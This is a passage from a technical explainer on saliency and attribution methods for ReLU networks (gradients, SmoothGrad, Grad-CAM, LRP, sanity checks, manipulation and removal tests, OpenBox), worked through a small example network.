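The same experiment compared ordinary networks with networks trained to resist such attacks. Networks trained with DiffAI had about a third as many regions along these lines as ordinary networks. Those trained with PGD had fewer regions on photographs but slightly more on digits. Fewer regions may therefore help a network resist attacks, but they don't seem to be necessary.

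### Averaging over nearby regions

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues proposed in 2017, averages the gradients at many copies of the input, each with random noise added. This weights each region's gradient by the probability that a noisy copy lands in that region.

Suppose we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both inputs at (3, 1). The border of h₃ is 0.447 away, so about 19% of the noisy copies cross it and turn h₃ on. Units h₁ and h₂ almost never switch off. The average row for y₁ is about (3.18, −1.37), compared with (3, −1) at the original input. The difference comes almost entirely from h₃, which makes y₁ more sensitive to both inputs when it is on.

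The average gradient is also an exact gradient, but of a blurred network whose output at each point is the original network's average output over noisy copies of that point. SmoothGrad therefore shows how the output responds on the scale of the noise. In trained image networks, the nearest border is usually so close that hardly any noisy copy stays in the original region.

Averaging over regions can help if the gradient changes erratically from one region to the next, because it cancels the erratic part and keeps what the regions have in common. It is a disadvantage for anyone who wants to measure the response to a very small change. The noise level determines the size of the changes that a SmoothGrad map describes, so the map means little if that level isn't reported.

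### Using only the upper layers

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a hidden layer, usually the last convolutional one. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the whole network is the Jacobian of the layers above that point times the Jacobian of the layers below it, and Grad-CAM uses only the first factor.

In the example network, the gradient of y₁ with respect to the hidden units h₁, h₂ and h₃ is (2, 1, −1). The units' values are 2, 2 and 0, so their contributions to y₁ are 4, 2 and 0. This calculation is gradient times input with the hidden units in place of the inputs.

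A convolutional layer arranges its units in channels, each a small grid that covers the whole image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each channel's grid, multiplies the channel's values by that average, adds up the channels, and sets negative results to zero. LayerCAM, a later method, instead multiplies each value by its own gradient. Suppose a channel has values 3 and 1 at two positions, with gradients 2 and −2. The average gradient is 0, so the channel adds nothing to the Grad-CAM map. LayerCAM's products are 6 and −2, and its map shows 6 at the first position.

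Both methods enlarge the grid to the size of the image to display the result. VGG16's last convolutional grid has 14 by 14 positions, so each position corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels. Enlarging the grid this way assumes that a unit responds mainly to the part of the image at its own grid position. The Jacobian of the lower layers would show which pixels the unit responds to, but neither method uses it. Their maps are smoother than gradient maps partly because they contain much less detail.

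### Changing the backward rule

The methods so far combine true derivatives. Other methods change how the backward pass handles ReLUs, so the result is no longer the network's Jacobian.

The oldest of these methods is the DeconvNet, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They wanted to see what the hidden layers of an image classifier responded to, and they used the pictures to find a design that beat the then-leading network. Simonyan and colleagues later showed that the DeconvNet computes nearly the same thing as a gradient, differing only at the ReLUs. A gradient blocks the signal at units that are off, while the DeconvNet blocks negative signals regardless of which units are on. Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg and colleagues, blocks both, so units that work against the output don't appear in the picture.

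The difference shows up in y₂, where the signal arriving at the hidden units is (−1, 1, 1):

| Rule | Signal after the ReLUs | Result for y₂ at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (−1, 1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| DeconvNet | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 3) |
| Guided backpropagation | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1) |

In the true gradient, the negative effect of x₁ through h₁ cancels its positive effect through h₂. Guided backpropagation removes the negative effect and keeps the positive one, so it scores x₁ as highly as x₂. These scores may be useful for seeing what excites a unit, but they don't correctly show which inputs would change the output.

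Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output's value instead of a slope and divides that value among the units below, layer by layer, down to the input. In the basic rule, each unit's share is proportional to its value times its weight. The value of y₁ is 6, which divides into 4 for h₁ and 2 for h₂. The sum entering h₁ is 3 − 1 = 2, so x₁ receives 3/2 of the 4, which is 6, and x₂ receives −1/2 of it, which is −2. The sum entering h₂ is 3 + 1 − 2 = 2, so its 2 divides into 3 for x₁, 1 for x₂ and −2 for the bias. The totals are 9 for x₁, −1 for x₂ and −2 for the bias, the same as with gradient times input.

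If the share of every active unit in a layer equals its value times its gradient, the basic LRP rule makes the same true in the layer below. Sarpong and Commey list this equivalence for ReLU networks without biases, and it also holds with biases if the biases keep their shares. Basic LRP therefore contains no information beyond the region's Jacobian and biases.

Other versions of LRP depart from the Jacobian. One common version divides the bias's share among the inputs. In the example, this gives 7.5 and −1.5, the same as integrated gradients from (0, 0). The two methods agree here because the network has only one hidden layer and all its hidden units are 0 at the baseline. In deeper networks they generally differ.

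The γ-rule multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ before calculating the shares, to emphasise evidence for the prediction. With the bias's share divided among the inputs and γ = 0.25, x₁ contributes about 6.95 to y₁ and x₂ contributes about −0.95. If γ is greater than 2, the contribution of x₂ becomes positive, even though raising x₂ lowers y₁. The total remains 6 throughout, so checking it would not reveal the wrong sign.

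### Softening the masks

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, replace the 0/1 masks in the backward pass with values between 0 and 1, which leaves the network's predictions unchanged. They argue that a hard mask can remove weak but consistent parts of a feature, and that a tiny change in the input can make those parts disappear or reappear. Their soft pullback multiplies the backward signal at each ReLU by a number that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the sum entering the unit goes from very negative to very positive.

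They justify this as an approximation to averaging over nearby inputs. If the sum entering a unit is z and varies around that value with standard deviation τ, the unit is on with probability Φ(z/τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With τ = 0.6, the value used in their experiments, h₃ in the example gets a mask of about 0.05 instead of 0, and the row for y₂ changes from (0, 2) to about (−0.05, 2.09). The −0.05 comes from the effect that x₁ has once h₃ switches on.

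In a network with one hidden layer, SmoothGrad uses the same formula as the soft pullback, but with a separate τ for each unit that depends on the noise and on the length of the unit's gradient. The soft pullback uses one τ for all the ReLUs and needs only one backward pass. In deeper networks, the soft pullback also assumes that nearby units switch independently, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

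Satkiewicz and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 photographs and three networks, two of them convolutional. They replaced gradients with soft pullbacks in four methods, including the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, and compared the results on five measures. Soft pullbacks did better in 46 of the 60 comparisons and worse in seven, and the other seven were inconclusive. On ResNet50, a measure of how much a small change in the image alters the map fell from 0.95 to 0.12. Infidelity, which measures how badly a map predicts the effect of perturbing the image, fell from 83 to 6.

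A map can predict changes in the output better than the true derivative because the derivative is exact only for input changes that stay inside the region. The tests make much larger changes, for which an average over many regions can be a better guide. The results support soft pullbacks as descriptions of the network's behaviour over those distances, not as more accurate Jacobians.

Satkiewicz and colleagues also change the image itself by taking several steps along the soft pullback for a chosen class. For the class "ostrich", this added necks, beaks and eyes to photographs that contained no ostrich, while the same procedure with gradients mostly added noise. However, the soft pullback maps for different classes were more alike than the gradient maps were. Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the classes share visual features, but this similarity could also mean that the maps are less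 specific to the class.

### Splitting the network in two

Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, rewrite a trained network f as the difference between two networks, g − h, in which raising an input can never lower the output. Their reason is that evidence in such networks only accumulates, so positive and negative effects can't cancel out of sight. The method rests on an identity for the ReLU:

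max(0, a − b) = max(a, b) − b

For h₃ in the example, a is 2x₂ and b is x₁, so its output at (3, 1) is max(2, 3) − 3 = 0. The unit is off, but both parts of the split still have the value 3, which an ordinary backward pass would lose.

Doing the same for every unit splits y₁ into g = 13 and h = 7. The gradient of g is (4, 1), the gradient of h is (1, 2), and their difference is the original row, (3, −1). The split shows that x₂ has effects in both directions, which the row combines into a single −1. But the split isn't unique, because adding the same increasing function to both g and h leaves f unchanged. The map of g therefore depends on how the network's weights represent the function.

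In deep networks, the gradients of g and h become extremely large because no terms cancel. Zimmermann and Loho control them by subtracting an offset, set by a number α, at each layer. At α = 0 the result is the true gradient of the split networks, at α = 0.5 it is a multiple of the original network's gradient, and for values in between it is neither.

They tested the maps on photographs with outlined objects, counting how often the highest-scoring pixel fell inside the object. For one layer of VGG16, the scores were:

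| α | Highest score inside the object |
|---|---|
| 0.50 (original gradient, rescaled) | 90% |
| 0.40 | 95% |
| 0.35 | 96% |
| 0.30 | 89% |
| 0 (true gradient of the split) | 40% |

A random map scored 46%, so the pure split did worse than chance, and the improvement depends on mixing it with the original gradient. This weakens the argument that the maps improve because evidence only accumulates, since that is strictly true only of the pure split, which did worst.

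Their main method, SplitCAM, applies a LayerCAM-style formula to the split network. On VGG16 it reached 94%, compared with 89% for guided backpropagation, the best of the older methods. On ResNet18 it matched LayerCAM at 97%. When they removed the highest-scoring pixels and measured how far the class score fell, LayerCAM did slightly better than SplitCAM on VGG16, and guided backpropagation did clearly better on ResNet18. A map can locate the object well without identifying the pixels the network depends on most, because a network may also use the background.

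Zimmermann and Loho also trained small networks on handwritten digits, writing each network as a difference g − h from the start and giving h an inverted image. The gradient of g then highlighted strokes that were present, and the gradient of h highlighted strokes that were missing. Baehrens and colleagues had seen a similar distinction in the signs of an ordinary gradient.

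## Testing whether a saliency map describes the model

People usually look at a saliency map to find out which parts of the input the network relied on. A gradient map is the exact derivative at almost every input, but a derivative only shows how the output responds to very small changes. The flat part of the bent line in the first section is a simple example of the difference. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) cites a proof, for one particular dataset, that the size of the gradient doesn't correspond to the relevant features.

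Different attribution methods also give different explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both ranked the features identically. Nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary trained network, so researchers test maps indirectly. They change the weights, the input's encoding or the input itself, and check whether the map responds as it should.

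### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map of what a network has learned should change when the learned weights are replaced with random ones. They replaced the weights in stages, from the output back toward the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They tested Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and small networks trained on images of digits and clothing.

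Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomised. Maps from guided backpropagation, which blocks negative signals on the way back, hardly changed. The paper originally reported that these maps did not depend on the weights at all, but Adebayo later posted a correction with the code, stating that randomising the lower layers does distort them, although randomising the upper layers does not. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) had also reported a bug in the original implementation that kept the maps identical when the lower layers changed.

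Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of Inception were randomised, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. But the rank correlation of signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found a rank correlation near zero for integrated gradients after randomising only the last layer.

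The outline remains because both methods multiply by the input. If we change the output weights of y₁ in the example network from (2, 1, −1) to (−1, 2, 1), the gradient row at (3, 1) changes from (3, −1) to (1, 3), and gradient times input changes from (9, −1) to (3, 3). But if x₂ were 0, x₂ times its gradient would be 0 with either set of weights. When the black background of a digit image is coded as zeros, the map is therefore zero there whatever the gradient, and the digit keeps its shape.

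Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they memorised more than 95% of the training set. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps again differed from those of normally trained networks, but guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit.

An untrained network's gradient map can trace an object. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network that slides one 3 by 3 filter over a greyscale image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to units that are on. In a uniform patch, the surrounding units are all in the same state, so neighbouring pixels have the same gradient. At an edge, some units are on and others are off, so the gradient varies. A random filter can therefore produce a map that looks like the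 output of an edge detector, which an observer could easily mistake for an explanation of the model.

### Objections to the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that the test should not be used to rank methods. One of their objections concerns structural similarity (SSIM), a common way to compare the maps before and after randomisation. It includes the factor

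(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a constant. Lower similarity counts as a better result. If the covariance can't be negative, the factor is smallest when it is zero, as it is on average for two maps of independent noise. So a method that returned random pixels would get an excellent score. Gradient maps of deep ReLU networks are often noisy, which gives them an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

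They also point out that randomising the top of a network leaves the bottom unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the upper layers can't either, whatever their weights, so a faithful map must score that pixel zero both before and after randomisation. In VGG16, they kept the lower layers and randomised everything above layer 12. Features such as a lake surface and grass stayed irrelevant in the LRP maps, and many outlines stayed relevant. Residual connections preserve even more, because they carry signals around the randomised layer. In a ResNet-34, the logits before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated, so faithful maps from before and after should also be similar.

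Binder and colleagues instead replaced the highest-scoring patches of an image with blurred copies and measured how the prediction changed. The ranking reversed, with guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP doing substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the test's result also depends on the task. A digit image contains only a digit, so a trained network and a random one may both produce maps that highlight it. They designed tasks where the correct map would look different. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a shape. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape, if there was one, and both reached 99% accuracy. In another task, each image showed two photographs side by side, and only one determined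 the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in their examples, and its maps for trained networks clearly differed from its maps for a random network.

This shows that guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned. But training on a new task can change the lower layers as well as the upper ones, so the result doesn't show that the maps depend on the upper layers. Passing the test also proves little by itself. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input so that the shape of the digit disappears from the map of a network trained on random labels, but a map of pure noise wouldn't show the digit either. Researchers still use the test, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), and it works best for ruling out methods whose maps stay the same when the network's behaviour changes.

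### Why some backward rules ignore the upper layers

Sixt and colleagues found that many modified backward rules fail in this way, and explained why an important group of them does. This group includes some versions of LRP that pass back only positive contributions. In these versions, each layer multiplies the backward signal by a matrix without negative entries, and products of such matrices tend to lose information.

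For example, take the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and two signals that start at right angles, (1, 0) and (0, 1):

| Layers passed | First signal | Second signal | Cosine of the angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

After three layers, the signals are almost the same apart from their length. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, which turns every signal into a multiple of one fixed vector. The upper layers can then change only the scale or sign of the map, and normalising the map for display removes the scale. Negative entries can prevent this. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) keeps the two signals at right angles through any number of layers.

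Sixt and colleagues measured this convergence on 200 photographs by sending pairs of random signals back through VGG16 and ResNet-50. For nearly all the modified backpropagation rules, the cosine similarity between the two signals reached at least 0.99. The exceptions were basic LRP, which matches gradient times input in these networks, and DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a reference input. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each affect the other. When they removed that interaction, DeepLIFT's signals converged too.

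The consequence is easiest to see when an image contains two objects. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, one positive-only version of LRP gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Most standard test images contain only one main object, which may be why this similarity went unnoticed for so long. Comparing the maps of two classes is a quick test, and because it requires no randomisation, it avoids Binder and colleagues' objection about partly randomised networks. Guided backpropagation also fails this test, but for a different reason. The matrix theorem doesn't apply to it because the extra ReLU in its backward pass makes that pass nonlinear.

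Deep Taylor Decomposition, a theoretical justification for several LRP rules, approximates each layer linearly around a reference point called a root point. In a ReLU network, the approximation is exact only if the root point is in the same linear region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf prove that if the root points are locally constant, the result has a form similar to gradient times input, but if they can vary with the layer's input, the theory can justify any map. In a small trained network, many of the root points chosen by the standard rules were outside the input's linear region, so the theory's assumption failed.

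### Shifting the input

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested whether saliency maps change when only the encoding of the input changes. They added a constant to the inputs and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate, so the original and adjusted networks have the same weights and make the same predictions. They propose a requirement called input invariance, under which a map should be only as sensitive to such a transformation as the model is.

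In the example network, suppose we store x₁ as u = x₁ + 1. The first hidden unit becomes ReLU(u − x₂ − 1), and the other two biases change in the same way. The input (3, 1) becomes (4, 1), and the local formula for y₁ changes from 3x₁ − x₂ − 2 to 3u − x₂ − 5.

| At the same point | Original coding | x₁ stored as x₁ + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output y₁ | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient row | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Gradient times input | 9 and −1 | 12 and −1 |
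| Bias | −2 | −5 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 7.5 and −1.5 | 8.93 and −1.93 |

The gradient row passes the test because adding a constant doesn't change a slope. The contribution of x₁ rises from 9 to 12 because contributions depend on where zero is, as the earlier example of subtracting an average showed. This shift differs from the earlier shift of the logits, which changes the rows but not the probabilities.

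Whether this is a fault depends on what zero means. If x₁ counts how many times a chemical group occurs in a molecule, zero means that the group is absent, and a contribution measured from zero is meaningful. Moving the zero then changes what the contribution measures. If x₁ is a temperature, the contribution in kelvin differs from the one in degrees Celsius, and the user probably did not intend a comparison with either zero. Preprocessed pixel values are usually more like the temperature.

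For integrated gradients, the change comes entirely from the baseline. In the new coding, (0, 0) stands for the original point (−1, 0), so the method attributes a rise of 7 instead of 6. If we recode the baseline along with the data, it becomes (1, 0), and the contributions return to 7.5 and −1.5. Kindermans and colleagues' result is therefore a good reason to choose a baseline deliberately and recode it with the data, but a weaker argument against using contributions at all. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* also shows integrated gradients and Deep Taylor Decomposition giving visibly different maps of the same photographs when the reference point changes.

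### Manipulating the map

The Jacobian jumps at the border of a region while the output stays continuous, so a small change to the input can change the saliency map considerably while hardly affecting the output. In the example network at x₁ = 3, raising x₂ from 1.49 to 1.51 crosses the border of h₃. This lowers y₁ only from 5.51 to 5.47 but changes the Jacobian row for y₁ from (3, −1) to (4, −3).

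*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) describes an attack that searches for small changes to an image that alter its saliency map but not its predicted label. In an example reproduced in *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019), the attack could change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The predicted labels stayed the same, but the maps from the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients shifted to parts of the image that a person wouldn't consider important. The attack moves the image along the boundary between two classes, rather than across it as an ordinary adversarial attack does, and the direction of the gradient can change along the boundary while the class stays the same.

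The 2017 paper attributes the problem to the network and not to the saliency methods. This seems right for the plain gradient, since both maps are correct derivatives at their own inputs. But whoever supplies the image can still influence the explanation, which is a problem for anyone who uses the map to justify a decision. The search in the earlier experiment by Lee and colleagues changed the gradients noticeably but few of the predictions, which suggests that an explanation can often be changed without changing the prediction.

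Whoever supplies the network has even more control over the saliency map, because they can build in the kind of fine ripple described earlier. Sixt and colleagues also cite work in which a slight change to a network's architecture produced arbitrary Grad-CAM maps.

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) proposes computing the map from a smoother version of the network. It replaces each ReLU with the softplus function,

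softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^(βz)) / β

which approaches the ReLU as β grows. Its slope rises gradually from 0 to 1 instead of jumping. The paper derives an upper bound on how much a map can change, and this bound is proportional to β, so a smaller β gives a more stable map.

With β = 5, the same step across the border of h₃ changes the row for y₁ from about (3.47, −1.95) to (3.52, −2.05). The jump has almost disappeared, but neither row is the derivative of the original network. In the paper's experiments, lowering β brought manipulated maps closer to the originals. For a network with one layer, the method is nearly equivalent to SmoothGrad with a noise level of about 1.74/β. SmoothGrad gave comparable protection but took much more computation because it needs many backward passes.

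### Removing what the map highlights

Removal tests compare a map with the network's response to larger changes. In a deletion test, one replaces the highest-scoring parts of the image first and records how quickly the network's confidence falls. In an insertion test, one starts from an empty image and restores the highest-scoring parts first. The usual summary is the area under the confidence curve, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

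The result depends on what replaces the removed parts of the input. At (3, 1) in the example network, setting x₁ to 0 lowers y₁ from 6 to −2, a drop of 8. If we instead replace x₁ with its average value, and that average is 3, nothing changes and x₁ looks irrelevant. When x₁ is set to 0, gradient times input predicts a drop of 9, which is wrong because the local formula stops applying when x₁ falls below 2 and h₃ switches on. A gradient map can therefore score poorly on a removal test for failing to predict changes outside the linear region, which the derivative doesn't describe.

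Replacing parts of an image with a fixed colour also creates images unlike any in the training data, and the network's confidence may fall for that reason alone. ROAR (for "remove and retrain") avoids this by removing the highest-scoring pixels from every image and training a new network on the result. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels contained useful information. In the results that Sixt and colleagues cite, removing the pixels scored highest by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation reduced accuracy less than removing pixels at random. However, ROAR tests a different network from the original. If two pixels carry the same information and the original network used only one, removing that pixel would greatly affect the original network, but a retrained network could use the other.

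Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the replacement matters. They tested seven saliency methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. One of their replacements was attention masking, which stops the transformer from using a patch at all instead of painting over it. These are some of the deletion scores, where lower is better:

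| Method | Black patches | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.336 |

HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients, and Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights. All three methods easily beat a random order with attention masking, but none clearly did with black patches. The black value was far outside the range of the scans, so the network probably reacted more to the patches themselves than to the missing tissue.

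Other choices also affected the ranking. Gradient Attention Rollout scored slightly better than Grad-CAM over the first 30% of the deletions, but they tied over the full curve. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all the classes, its insertion score fell from 0.637 to 0.528, close to the 0.505 of a random order. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from targeting a specific class, which methods based on attention alone don't do. The study covers a single network with a test accuracy of 57% and doesn't include plain gradient maps, so its ranking may not hold in other cases. Its evidence that the replacement matters is stronger, because the scores changed while the network and the maps stayed the same.

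### What the impossibility theorems cover

The theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues apply to attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at a baseline. It is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models are the sum of its attributions for each model. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature to different combinations of the others. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result more broadly, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

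Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the possible models are varied enough, as neural networks are, attributions from such methods cannot be used to answer some questions about the model's behaviour near an input any better than random guessing. An example is whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output.

A case with one input shows the main idea. Compare two functions for positive x:

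- f(x) = x/2
- g(x) = 2x − 3·ReLU(x − 1)

Both functions are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, so a complete method with a baseline of 0 must give x a contribution of 1 for both. But at x = 2, the slope of f is 0.5 and the slope of g is −1. Raising x slightly would increase f and decrease g, even though x has the same contribution to both. With several inputs, completeness alone doesn't determine each contribution, so the general theorem also needs linearity.

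Plain gradients are linear but not complete, so these theorems don't cover them. In the example, the gradient gives the correct direction for both functions, but it can't show how either function got from 0 to 1.

So we have to choose the question before the tool. For questions about small changes, taking a derivative or rerunning the network on a changed input is more direct.

### Training networks for better maps

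The training procedure also affects the maps. Adversarial training finds a small change to each training image that increases the loss, then trains the network on the changed image. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) reports that networks that resist such changes have gradient maps that look more like the object in the image, and argues that this is true of robust networks in general, however they were trained.

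*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) found that adversarial training has a drawback for saliency maps too. It compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added smoothing block. The block blurs the feature maps after an early layer, mixes the channels and adds the result to the unblurred maps. These operations are all linear, so a ReLU network with this block still has an exact local formula.

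For plain gradient maps, they measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is higher when a few pixels have most of the score. They also measured how much the map changes relative to the change in the logits, where lower is better:

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST: accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Sparsity | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
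| Map change relative to logits | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10: accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Map change relative to logits | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette: accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Map change relative to logits | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser, and they changed less when random noise was added to the image. But they changed more relative to the change in the logits. Smoothing recovered over half of this lost stability on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette, but almost none on CIFAR-10. On a removal test, plain gradient maps from the smoothed networks scored slightly better than those from ordinary networks on Fashion-MNIST (0.23 against 0.22) and CIFAR-10 (0.24 against 0.20), and clearly better on ImageNette (0.19 against 0.13).

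Bhusal and colleagues use a single-layer model, H(w·x), to explain the role of smoothness. If the second derivative of H is at most M in absolute value, moving the input by a distance d changes the gradient by at most M‖w‖²d. A ReLU has no such M because its slope jumps at zero. The bound therefore motivates the method but guarantees nothing about the ReLU networks people usually apply it to.

Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision also rated, from 1 to 5, whether the maps gave enough information to understand the decision. The average rating was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. When asked to choose the most comprehensible map, 58% chose the smoothed network's. These ratings measure whether people find a map convincing, and people might also find an edge detector's output convincing. A clearer map from a retrained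 network explains that network, which was wrong about a third of the time on ImageNette, rather than the more accurate network it replaced.

### A significance test for salient regions

Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, use piecewise linearity to test whether a highlighted region could be due to noise. In their example, a saliency map highlights a possible tumour in a brain scan. They compare the average brightness of that region with that of the same region in a healthy person's scan.

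An ordinary significance test would be misleading, because the network picked the region after seeing the scan. The largest of 100 random numbers from a standard normal distribution is typically about 2.5, which would look significant (p ≈ 0.01) to someone who didn't know it was the largest of 100. To correct for this, Miwa and colleagues calculate how unusual the difference is among only the scans for which the method would have highlighted the same region.

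Finding those scans would be very hard for an arbitrary function, but it is manageable for a piecewise linear one:

1. Vary the brightness difference z while holding everything else about the two scans fixed. The possible scans then form a straight line.
2. Find where the line crosses from one linear region to the next.
3. Within each piece, the map's score at every pixel is an affine function of z. Solve for the values of z at which each score passes the threshold for being highlighted.
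4. Keep the intervals of z that give the same highlighted region as the real scan, and compute the p-value from the normal distribution restricted to those intervals.

The demonstration uses CAM, a forerunner of Grad-CAM that combines the last convolutional layer's channels using the output weights. In one scan without a tumour, the ordinary p-value was 0.00 and the corrected one was 0.43. In one with a tumour, both were 0.00. On simulated images containing only noise, the corrected test kept the false positive rate at the intended 5%, while the ordinary test did not.

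The calculation assumes that the noise is Gaussian, independent between pixels and of known size, which is only approximately true of real scans. A small p-value shows that the highlighted tissue differs from the reference, but not that the network based its prediction on that difference. The method should extend to plain gradient maps. Step 3 is simpler for these maps because the scores are constant within each linear region, so the highlighted area can change only at a border between regions.

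## Explaining and auditing predictions with the region's linear model

Anyone who can read a linear regression can read the formula that a network uses in one linear region. This appeals to banks and others who have to justify individual decisions, and several tools extract the formula for every case in a dataset. How much these formulas explain depends largely on how many cases share each one. One formula can cover thousands of cases in a very small network, but in larger networks almost every case has its own. An auditor of a larger network therefore has to summarise thousands of formulas and check the summary against the network's outputs.

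### Ranking inputs by their derivatives

Researchers were already ranking a network's inputs by partial derivatives in the mid-1990s, mostly to describe a whole dataset rather than a single prediction. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020) cites papers from 1994 and 1995 on using derivatives to find and drop irrelevant inputs.

A method from 1991 instead takes the product of the weights along each path from an input to the output and adds up the absolute values. In the example network, x₁ reaches y₂ along three paths with products of −1, 1 and −1, so its total is 3 before rescaling, although the sensitivity of y₂ to x₁ at (3, 1) is 0, as shown earlier. A later version keeps the signs and gives −1, which is the sensitivity where all three units are on.

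Derivatives account for the activation pattern, but every case has one per input, so they need a summary. *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (2023) gives rules based on the mean and standard deviation of each input's sensitivity over the data. If both are near zero, the input has no relationship with the output. If only the standard deviation is near zero, the relationship is linear. A large standard deviation indicates a nonlinear relationship. The mean alone would be misleading. For example, if the output is |x| and half the cases have negative x, the slopes of −1 and 1 average to zero. The usual importance score is therefore the mean of the squared sensitivities, which is 1 here.

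That score can also understate the importance of an input that affects only a few cases. An input with a slope of 5 in one case in a hundred and 0 in the rest scores 0.25, while an input with a slope of 1 in every case scores 1. Yet the first input may decide the outcome for the few people it affects. *Metric Tools* proposes α-curves, which show how an input's sensitivity is distributed. Reporting the largest sensitivities next to the average serves the same purpose.

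Networks that predict equally well can have different derivatives. If two inputs x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, the formulas 3x₁ and 3x₂ predict equally well, but each is sensitive only to the input it uses. Pizarroso and colleagues are therefore too optimistic in repeating the claim that networks which predict accurately enough will have the same derivatives, whatever their structure and training. Real inputs are often strongly correlated, which is a problem when one is a protected attribute such as sex or race.

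### OpenBox: one formula for many images

In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) proposed OpenBox, a method for extracting the linear formulas of a network's regions. OpenBox runs each training case through the network and records its activation pattern. When a pattern is new, OpenBox computes W and b from the masked weight matrices and stores them with the inequalities that define the region.

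OpenBox explains a prediction with decision features and boundary features. The decision features are the rows of W, which show how the region's formula uses the inputs. The boundary features show why the case is in that region. They are the coefficients of the inequalities that define the region, after redundant inequalities are removed.

At (3, 1) in the example network, the decision features for y₁ are (3, −1). The region has three inequalities: x₁ − x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ > 2 and −x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 0. Any point that satisfies the last two also satisfies the first, so the first is redundant and the boundary features are (1, 1) and (−1, 2). The region's linear formula for y₁ applies at (3, 1) because x₁ and x₂ add up to more than 2 and x₂ is at most half of x₁.

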